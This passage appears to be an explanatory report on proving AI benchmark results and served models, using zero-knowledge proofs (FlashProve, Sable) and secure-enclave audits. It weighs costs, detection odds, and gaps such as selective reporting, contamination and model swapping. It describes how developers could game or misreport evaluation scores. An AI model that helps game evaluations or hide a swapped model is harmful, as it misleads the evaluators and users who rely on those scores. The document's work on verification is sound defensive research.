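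*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs much less computation. The developer commits to all the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along sampled paths through the network. The method catches an error only if the error affects a sampled path, and each check exposes some of the weights.

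### From committed weights to the model being served

To prove a closed model's score on GPQA Diamond with FlashProve, a developer would first commit to the model's weights. For a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick, this takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte file. The commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

The developer then asks the model each of the 198 questions and requests a one-letter answer. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable one after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, so one proof can cover a one-letter answer. Making 198 proofs at 110 tokens per second takes about 31 minutes. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, for a total of 3.7 gigabytes.

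A reader downloads the commitment and the proofs and checks them on an ordinary processor in just under an hour. The reader also confirms that the proofs cover all 198 questions with the published prompt, then marks the answer letters against the answer key. If 150 are right, the committed model scored 75.8%.

Months later, the reader wants to know whether the developer still serves that model. The reader sends it a new question, receives an answer and only then asks for a proof against the original commitment. If the developer has switched to a cheaper model that gives a different answer, it can't produce one. Suppose the developer uses the cheaper model for 10% of requests. The chance that k random challenges all miss it is

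0.9^k

so 29 challenges give a 95% chance of catching it. If the cheaper model gives the same answer half the time, the reader needs 59.

An honest developer could fail this check too. FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different token from the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. To avoid failing, the developer would have to serve the whole-number version or agree with readers on a looser check. FlashProve has an optional looser check that covers every token of a stored reply. Solberg points out that this check still doesn't verify random sampling, and that it accepts a reply someone has cut short as a shorter reply.

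An outside safety evaluator could use the same check. Pogorelec notes that evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

### Signed results from a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs there. The chip also holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign records of the software it has loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to run benchmarks inside an enclave.

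An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The enclave starts from published software, generates an encryption key and signs a record of both. Once the developer and the auditor have checked this record, they encrypt the weights and the test so that only the enclave can open them. Neither party sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record to a public log:

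(H(model), H(code), H(questions), score, signature)

The developer then serves the model from an enclave too. That enclave compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. With each reply, the user gets a signed record that ties the reply to the tested model and its score.

Because the signed record covers the test code, this design can handle scoring methods that would be very hard to include in a zero-knowledge proof. It also doesn't need a whole-number version of the model.

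Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. Those enclaves have no graphics processor, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, which is consistent with its results for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With answers of 1,000 tokens each, GPQA Diamond would take about 30 hours and cost $11.50 in the enclave, compared with 16 minutes and $0.24 on the graphics processor. The researchers expect an overhead of as little as five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

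Storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 let it fit into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the 16-bit model, though a difference in context size contributed to the gap. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and then serve the full one. The signed record proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two would get the same score.

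Readers also have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. Running the test on several makers' chips would let readers choose which to trust, but a single broken enclave could leak the weights or the questions. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, warns that protection on the H100 doesn't extend to sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious weakness if the developer owns the machine, because the developer has a reason to cheat. Running the test on someone else's computers would be safer.

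### What a proven score leaves open

South and colleagues concede that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The developer of Garrulus deliberately trained the model on a copy of Winogrande, and could still have attached a valid proof to its Winogrande score. A company could likewise prove that its model completed 32% of a set of hacking tasks with one attempt at each, even though the model would have completed 59% with ten attempts.

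A dated commitment can help rule out contamination. If a developer commits to its weights on Monday and an examiner writes new questions on Tuesday, the model can't have trained on those questions, though it may have trained on similar ones.

Proofs alone do not prevent selective reporting, because a developer can prove ten results and publish only the best, which biases the published score upward. Committing to a test plan in advance would make this harder. The plan would list the hash of every version to be tested, the exact questions and prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and the score that will count as the result. The developer would put a commitment to the plan in a public log, run the tests, and then reveal the plan with a proof for every run in it, so that any missing run would be obvious. This would provide the record of a finalized candidate list that Yang and Chen want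 from leaderboards.

A developer could still run the test in private first and write its plan around the best result. To prevent this, the tester could withhold the questions until the plan is in the log. If a model's answers involve chance, someone other than the developer should also choose the random seed, the number that determines the outcome. Sable already allows for this by deriving the seed from a value the user supplies.

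A developer could also cheat by logging ten plans and revealing only the most flattering one. Readers can guard against this if the log ties every plan to a named developer and they treat an unrevealed plan as a bad sign. A developer could still evade this safeguard by testing through a second company.

Enclaves could enforce much of such a plan. If the questions exist only inside the enclave, every attempt has to go through it, and the enclave can log it. But someone who controls the machine could cut the connection before a poor score reaches the log, and Schnabl and colleagues don't try to prevent that kind of interference. The enclave would therefore need to log the start of each test before showing the model a question.

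### Prototypes and products

Enclave hardware is already on sale, but the audit system of Schnabl and colleagues is a prototype. So is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as progress on a research problem. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove its protocol secure, but doesn't promise that its released code matches the protocol exactly.

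Other systems are at a similar stage. The startup Attestable announced a product in August 2026 and published early results from a single H100. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from commercial services, including randomly sampled ones, without changing how those services run. One of its proofs, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

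No developer appears to have published a benchmark score with a cryptographic or hardware proof. Developers of open models have little reason to. With Sable, proving 198 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each would cost about $12.70, while rerunning them would cost about 30 cents. The proof is worthwhile only if many people want to check the result or can't run the model themselves, since checking the proof takes about an hour on a single processor core. Sable is unsuitable for closed models, which outsiders can't rerun, because its proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve hides the weights, but its makers have not run a benchmark with it.
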